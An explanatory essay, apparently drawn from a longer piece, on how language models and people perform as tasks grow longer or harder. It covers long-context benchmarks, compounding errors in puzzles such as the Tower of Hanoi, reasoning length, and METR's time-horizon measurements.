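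Karpinska and colleagues also asked readers how much of the book was needed to check 121 of the pairs. About 12% needed only a sentence or two, 40% needed one longer passage, and 48% needed reasoning about the whole book. On average, the models got 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs right and 41.6% of the whole-book pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on an older kind of test, in which the model has to find one sentence hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, but scored only 40.2% on NoCha, so its main problem was probably not locating a single fact. There is no similar breakdown for people, and no human scores for shorter and longer novels, so NoCha does not show how human accuracy changes with the length of the book or the spread of the evidence.

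### Padding

The studies that control length more closely tested only models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) took short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information needed and the question. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without padding, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it writes that x2 equals 100, then that it doesn't have the value of x2, and concludes that x3 can't be determined.

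To check whether models were failing to find the information, Du and colleagues separately asked them to copy it word for word. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without padding.

The padding in that experiment was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the models. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and the two small open models they tested, Llama and Mistral, still did worse. They then blocked the models from processing the padding at all, so that only the distance between the problem and the question changed. On school maths, 30,000 tokens of blocked padding lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.1% to 66.5% and Mistral's from 64.5% to 49.4%. Distraction can't have caused these drops. Du and colleagues suggest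 that training leaves models biased towards certain positions in a text.

Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the general-knowledge questions, which would leave it at 14.6%, well below the chance level of 25%. It may have refused to answer or used the wrong format, which would be a failure caused by an auxiliary demand. Claude's published figures on two other tasks are identical, probably because of a copying error, so its results need caution.

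People would presumably lose almost no accuracy when the padding was blank. When it consisted of essays, their accuracy would depend on whether they read them. Either way, a model that becomes less accurate with padding has a weakness that people probably don't share, but the study included no human participants, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Du and colleagues tested one remedy that resembles taking notes, in which the model first copied out the relevant information and then answered from that copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%.

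The difficulty of a long text depends on the task as well as the length. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and changed the task. In one version, a model has to find a run of consecutive words that meet certain conditions. In another, it has to find all such runs, although the text contains only one. The answer is the same, but most models did much worse on the second version, so a score at 128,000 tokens can depend heavily on the question.

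### Rankings at 128,000 tokens and at a million

Some models decline faster than others as texts get longer. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models at up to eight lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens, on seven abilities such as finding a passage, answering questions, and understanding code. For each ability, they plotted accuracy against length and calculated the curve's average height, first up to 128,000 tokens and then up to a million. They combined these averages with the scores on LongBench v2 and the other set of 100 questions, which are the same for both ranges.

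| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 (1st) | 68.5 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2nd) | 70.5 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3rd) | 67.8 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4th) | 58.2 (8th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 72.0 (7th) | 63.1 (5th) |

Twenty of the 26 models changed rank between the two ranges, but only seven moved by two places or more. The change in first place from Gemini to Claude is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Gemini's 0.7-point lead up to 128,000 tokens could be chance, and Claude's 2-point lead up to a million is borderline. GPT-5.2's fall from fourth to eighth is far too large to be chance.

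The fall isn't necessarily a gradual loss of ability, though. The method weights each length according to its distance from its neighbours, and the lengths double each time, so the two longest (512,000 and a million tokens) make up about 63% of the average for most abilities. GPT-5.2 has a context window of 400,000 tokens (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026, *LOCA-bench*), and Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model. GPT-5.2 therefore received only part of the text at the two longest lengths. Its average for finding passages dropped from 88 to 47, but its average for learning from examples in the text stayed close to 98.

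Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test with agents, models that use software tools to complete a task. One task is to collect exam details from course pages and emails and put them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the number of courses and messages grows, which increases the information from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time and GPT-5.2 72%. At 128,000 tokens, Claude scored 34.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 38.7%. With 75 attempts per length, GPT-5.2's lead at 128,000 tokens could be due to chance, but the loss of Claude's 24-point lead is not.

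Neither study tested people. A million tokens would take someone more than 50 hours to read, so measuring human accuracy over the full range would be very expensive. Testing people on the agent tasks would be more practical, since an office worker could do the spreadsheet task with a few emails or with several hundred. People would probably also do worse with more emails, but it isn't clear whether they would decline as steeply as the models.

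### Less checking after a long text

Added text can also change how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models in thinking mode 400 olympiad maths problems, presenting each problem once on its own and once after a long, irrelevant extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
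|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

All five models wrote less and got fewer problems right. The smallest drops in accuracy could each be chance, but it is unlikely that all five models would drop by chance. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less after the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

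Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. The largest reduction in reasoning length in the study, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell by less than a point.

Rodionov and colleagues examined which part of the reasoning got shorter, using another Qwen model on easier maths problems. The added Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning up to the first possible answer by 12%, and the reasoning after it, where models usually check their work, by 36%. In a further test, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

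Telling the models to think as hard as possible didn't stop irrelevant text from shortening their reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, the instruction made the reasoning about 14% longer both with and without the added Shakespeare, so the Shakespeare still shortened it by 51%. Extra training on problems with irrelevant text kept one small model's reasoning close to its normal length, but the model's accuracy still fell when the added text was long.

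Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with two of the models. The added text reduced accuracy mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty and did little harm on the easy ones, so a test that pads only easy problems could miss most of the effect. The study has no human data either. People might also check their work less after reading many pages of Shakespeare, but they could skip the extract, and a human baseline would have to record whether they did.

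## More reasoning steps

Checking matters more in long problems than in short ones, because one uncaught mistake can spoil everything after it. The simplest account assumes that a test-taker gets each step right with probability q, and that errors are independent and never corrected. The probability of getting k steps right in a row is then q^k. The table uses invented values of q, 98% for people and 99.5% for the model.

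| Steps | People | Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.5% | +1.5 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 97.5% | +7.1 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 77.8% | +41.4 |
| 500 | 0.0% | 8.2% | +8.2 |

The model's advantage on a single step never changes, but as steps are added, the gap in overall accuracy grows from 1.5 points to 41 and then shrinks. Converting to log odds doesn't fix this, because accuracy doesn't follow a logistic curve. The model's lead in log odds is 1.4 at five steps, 1.8 at 50 and 7.7 at 500, so a logistic regression would show a growing lead even though neither test-taker has changed.

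These assumptions don't hold for real test-takers. People differ in accuracy. Suppose half of a group never makes a mistake and the other half gets 96% of steps right. The group still averages 98% per step, but at 50 steps it would score 56% instead of 36%, because the careful half still gets everything right. People also check their work. Someone who makes errors on 2% of steps but fixes four out of five of them has an effective error rate of 0.4% and scores 82% at 50 steps, ahead of a model that never checks. Errors can also become more common as a solution gets longer, which makes accuracy fall faster than q^k predicts.

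### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. Apple released the paper in June 2025, and it started a long public argument. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

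In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides, which takes 24 moves with four of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

The researchers gave each model about 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. A program then carried out the listed moves and accepted any solution that broke no rules and ended in the right arrangement, even if it took more moves than necessary.

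On the smallest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did at least as well without thinking mode as with it. Thinking mode gave a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions scored zero on the largest ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models in thinking mode began to fail at seven or eight disks. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until about the size where they started failing, and then wrote less, leaving most of their token allowance unused.

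Compounding errors would produce a steep fall in accuracy like the one Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse, even without a sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, one more disk roughly squares the accuracy. An accuracy of 50% would fall to 25% with one more disk, 6% with two and less than 1% with three. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on eight disks, and the researchers say it collapsed at nine. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, and at that rate a model would often fail all 25 attempts.

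The models apparently made more errors per move on larger puzzles, though. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. On eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all attempts go wrong by move 50, a constant error rate would also spoil about a third of the 31-move solutions. Claude also got past move 100 on ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 on twelve. Compounding explains much of the steepness, but something about the larger puzzles also made the early moves harder.

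In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. They take this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This is a reasonable reading for the Tower of Hanoi, since the algorithm specifies every move. The evidence from Checker Jumping is much weaker, because the algorithm in that prompt only tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution.

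### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Its first version listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author, so RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* mistakenly credited the company. C. Opus was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and the human author was Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. The second version names only Lawsen. A footnote explains that Claude did enough to be first author but that the preprint server doesn't allow it to be listed.

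Lawsen later said that the paper was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as having intended it as "obvious satire", and the news site The Decoder reports that he called it full of errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, took this as a vindication of Apple, and writes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the Apple paper's conclusions still look basically correct. Even if Lawsen's paper was a joke, several of its arguments deserve an answer.

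The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on those cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600. In the first version of his paper, he put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, but he assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. He dropped that assumption after readers objected, and argued instead that models choose to stop early. He quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first illegal move usually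 comes long before the end. Stopping to save space would leave the list unfinished, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm number. This shows that the models know the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is quoted in The Decoder asking why anyone should judge the model alone when chatbots come with tools for running code. Both positions are defensible because they concern different abilities, but a person allowed to write a program could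 also solve the 15-disk puzzle.

Finally, Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes little thought once the player knows the pattern, while Blocks World has many possible moves to choose from. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree. The models they tested solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that took about ten. The researchers suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and so in the models' training data. They therefore compare different sizes of the same puzzle, not different puzzles.

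### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and restarted the model from the current arrangement. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is evidence against output length as the main explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that none of the models it tested cut their answers short.

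When two copies of Gemini took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They usually made no illegal moves but kept looping without reaching the goal. The formula q^k doesn't cover this failure, because no single step is an error.

River Crossing showed the opposite pattern. Once every puzzle had a solution, Gemini reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is over. Pairs stay together, so nobody is ever near another pair's agent without their own. With a boat for three, that routine is impossible and few sequences work. Accuracy plotted against the number of pairs would fall and then rise, so the number of pairs doesn't work as a scale of difficulty.

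Newer models show similar drops. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. They propose that accuracy should decline gradually if a model really reasons, and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But in their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, errors compound with each step, so any solver with a constant error rate, including a careful person, would show an abrupt drop. They also define the point of collapse as the steepest part of the accuracy curve, which every falling curve has.

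A different way of using the models removes the limit almost entirely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of the Tower of Hanoi to a separate call to a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

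1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 99%, a model that gives one answer per move would almost certainly make an error within a few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million per move, which gives about a 99% chance of completing the million or so moves of the 20-disk puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues report completing more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models without thinking mode.

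Voting works only if the wrong answers vary, because a mistake that the model makes most of the time will win the vote. To reduce this risk, the system discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, which often accompany other errors. The system also only had to carry out the steps, since the division into steps was fixed in advance. Even so, the result shows that the limit near eight disks applies to a model working through the whole puzzle alone, and that a system with error correction can go much further.

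### What people would score

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, so their accuracy curves have no human baseline. Neither did Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, although they write that River Crossing with more than 100 pairs would challenge human solvers. The collapse at eight disks is therefore a result about certain models, and it doesn't show whether people do better at that size or any other.

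How well people would do on longer puzzles depends heavily on how they play. *LEAD* (2026), a study of models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the resulting arrangement. A person with wooden disks can't make the second kind of error, because the disks show the arrangement. They would also notice before putting a large disk on a small one. The Apple program accepted detours, so this person could make unnecessary moves, recover and still pass, and would mostly fail by giving up. Someone who had to type 255 moves without looking at any disks would be closer to the models' situation and would probably do much worse.

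Stamina would matter too. At two seconds a move, eight disks take eight and a half minutes, ten take 34 minutes and twelve take more than two hours. At the larger sizes, a human baseline would reflect people's patience and pay as well as their accuracy, as LongBench v2's probably did.

The Apple paper compares models with people once, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. If so, the models' 2024 scores overstate their ability, and comparing them with people on that contest alone would favour the models.

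### Human minutes and model tokens

More steps also take more effort. People take longer on harder problems, and models in thinking mode write more. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda and colleagues (2025), compared the two on the same problems. Across seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic, models wrote longer reasoning on the problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

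Some of this could be due to reading, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between an item's length and the time people took, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. A clear correlation remained for at least one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used people's accuracy instead of their time and found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on everyday reasoning items that people more often got wrong.

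Critics dispute what the match means, and Wang (2026) summarises their replies to de Varda and colleagues in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. Dujmović objects that a correlation in behaviour doesn't show that the underlying processes are similar. Vankov and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, which is odd if the extra text helps the model solve them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the effort setting doesn't change the match with human times either. So the length of a model's reasoning may be a fair indicator of which problems are hard without being a measure of how much thinking they need.

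Wang also asks whether longer attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail. The main data come from 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and fills in a grid. They include 4,091 human attempts, along with attempts by models in thinking mode. The models' reasoning was again somewhat longer on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

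When attempts at the same puzzle are compared, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had reasoning about 26% longer than their successful ones. Without matching the puzzles, the models' reasoning was more than twice as long in failed attempts as in successful ones, but that comparison mixes easy puzzles with hard ones. Some people gave up early. Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits halved the link between time and success, so longer attempts partly reflect that people kept working.

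A test of intuitive reasoning showed a similar pattern, though the effect in people was weak enough to be chance. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for people, and also for models when they were analyzed alone. When people and models were analyzed together, the models' slope was negative again. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the results are weak evidence. The arithmetic problems in the same collection were uninformative because every model in thinking mode scored at the ceiling.

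The visual puzzle data also have weaknesses. They don't identify the participants, so the people who took longer may have been more able or more diligent. And each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison of right and wrong answers is between different models. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, got 20 of 400 right and DeepSeek-R1 got 61 of 298. If the weaker models also write more, wrong answers will be longer on average even if no model writes more when it fails.

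*ShorterBetter* (2025) avoids that problem, at least for small models. The researchers had two models answer each of 150 maths problems ten times, and kept the problems that a model got right only some of the time. Wrong answers were longer than the same model's right answers to the same problem, by an average of about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for the other.

This may be consistent with the Apple result, where models wrote less once the puzzles were too large for them, because the comparisons differ. Wang and *ShorterBetter* compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, while Apple compares problems of increasing size. A model might ramble when it is close to a solution and stop early when it is far from one. According to The Decoder, Chan regards stopping early as good judgement, since writing out thousands of moves by hand invites errors. People who quit a hard puzzle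 after 16 edits may be making a similar judgement.

Longer failures don't show that the extra reasoning is wasted, either. A model may solve hard problems only by sometimes writing at length, even if many of those long attempts fail. To test whether the extra reasoning helps, Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly chosen token limits and checking whether accuracy keeps rising with the limit. Researchers could do the same with people by assigning them different deadlines at random, which would also show how much a human baseline depends on the time allowed.

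## Tasks that take people hours or days

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it. The evaluation group METR does this, mainly for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. People took three seconds to say which of four files was a shell script, one minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, took 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

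Unlike the number of disks or nested clauses, human time puts very different tasks on one scale. It also predicts fairly well which tasks models fail. Across the tasks, the models' average failure rate had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of human time. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. On METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work.

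### From attempts to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, get the same instructions and tools as the models, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

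Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR turns the results into passes and fails. It fits a logistic curve to them, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nobody can guess the answer to most of these tasks, so the formula has no chance level and simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time, and β is the slope. The curve passes 50% when t equals h, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of five task lengths, with these invented results.

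| Human time | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve each time the task doubles in length, which corresponds to a β of 1. The 50% horizon is two hours.

Real results don't fit a curve this neatly, so METR's program searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a task in a family of four has half the weight of a task on its own.

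### 50% or 80%

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p, equal to h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). In the example, the 80% horizon is two hours divided by four, or 30 minutes, and the 99% horizon is 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

One model can have a longer horizon than another at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. Suppose a second model has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a β of 2. Its 80% horizon is 45 minutes, so it trails the first model at 50% but leads at 80%. Some reversals in real data may be noise, though. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. Models with the same slope rank in the same order at every success rate.

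The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, METR estimated 12 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%.

Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that take people a few seconds, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

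A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. A model that fails a two-hour task will therefore often fail it again on a second try.

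### The newest horizons

The table gives 50% horizons with METR's confidence intervals. The first four come from METR's January update (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR later corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the January figures may be somewhat too high.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
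|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. METR had 228 tasks by then, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

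*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the interval around a 40-hour horizon were proportionally as wide as Opus 4.6's, it would run from about 18 to 220 hours. The added long tasks should narrow the interval, but METR has to know how long those tasks take people.

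### How long a task takes a person

As of January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had to estimate the length of the rest. METR calculated that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their ratings, since some are at the top of the list only because their estimates are too high. Correcting for this might lower the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

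Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are, because many of the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. In the original study, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at its main set of tasks, and dropped the failures along with attempts that broke the rules, for example by using AI tools. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

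The horizons also depend on which people METR timed. They were skilled but new to the material, as a freelancer would be, and METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. On a few issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. At those ratios, a maintainer would need between 7 and 24 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours, so a model's two-hour horizon would be much shorter if it were based on maintainers' times.

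### Why a two-hour horizon does not equal a person at two hours

METR's chart uses people's attempts to set the difficulty levels and gives success rates at each level only for models. Without success rates for people, the chart can't show how large the gap between models and people is or where it closes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model matches people at that level.

People's own success rate at two hours is not 50% except by coincidence, and it depends on whether they have a deadline. In the original study, about 62% of attempts counted as successful. Suppose that rate applied to two-hour tasks, and that half of the successful people finished in under two hours, as they would if the geometric mean was also the median. Then people with unlimited time would succeed 62% of the time and people with a two-hour deadline 31%. A model with a two-hour horizon would be behind the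 first group and ahead of the second. (The true human rate on such tasks could be quite different, since the 62% covers tasks of all lengths and the discarded rule-breakers may have been able to succeed.)

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long the model works. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model has a two-hour deadline. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

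### The same hours for both sides

Researchers can instead give people and models the same task and the same number of hours. Each time budget is then a difficulty level, with more hours making the task easier. Wijk and colleagues did this in RE-Bench, a 2024 test with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. People were told to get the best score they could. Budgets ranged from 2 to 32 hours, and the best agents scored higher than people under the shortest budgets but lower under the longest.

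That was a real crossover, and it depended on how well each side used extra time. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by models of that period on METR's tasks. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and OpenAI's o1 gave up or submitted its answer too early in 16 of 32. Another 20 hours would do little to help an agent that fails in either of these ways.

Models have since passed people at the eight-hour mark on some of the same problems. METR includes RE-Bench tasks in its suite and counts an attempt as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025, the best models usually fell short of that average. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, reached it in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Unless a few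 extreme scores skewed the average, about half of the people would have reached it, so Opus 4.6 was more reliable than they were.

On these tasks, any crossover has therefore moved beyond eight hours. It has probably moved further with the models released since, but a pass mark only shows whether a model reaches the eight-hour average, not how far above it the model scores. We therefore can't tell how far the crossover has moved, or whether people or models would score higher after 32 hours. METR also limits models by tokens as well as time, so people and models don't have equal budgets. The tasks suit Opus 4.6, which is especially good at optimisation problems with a score to improve. Their text is public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

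### Equal human times, unequal difficulty

Human time doesn't rise evenly with difficulty for models, even within METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for models from the models' results and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for them. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship could also flatten or steepen beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks turned out to be barely harder for models than day-long ones, a large jump in the horizon would represent only a small improvement.

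Two tasks of the same length can also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for messiness from 0 to 16, based on features such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others. For each extra point, models' success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Their tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

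In its November update, METR tested models on some of this less tidy work. The models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

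OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons and finds the METR-style figure 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work. But the longer figure is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

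If some requests from staff are impossible, they also lower the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. In the invented example, suppose that 15% of tasks at every length can't be done and that the curve describes the rest. The 50% horizon falls from two hours to 84 minutes, while the 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to seven and a half. If 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however good it was at the other tasks.

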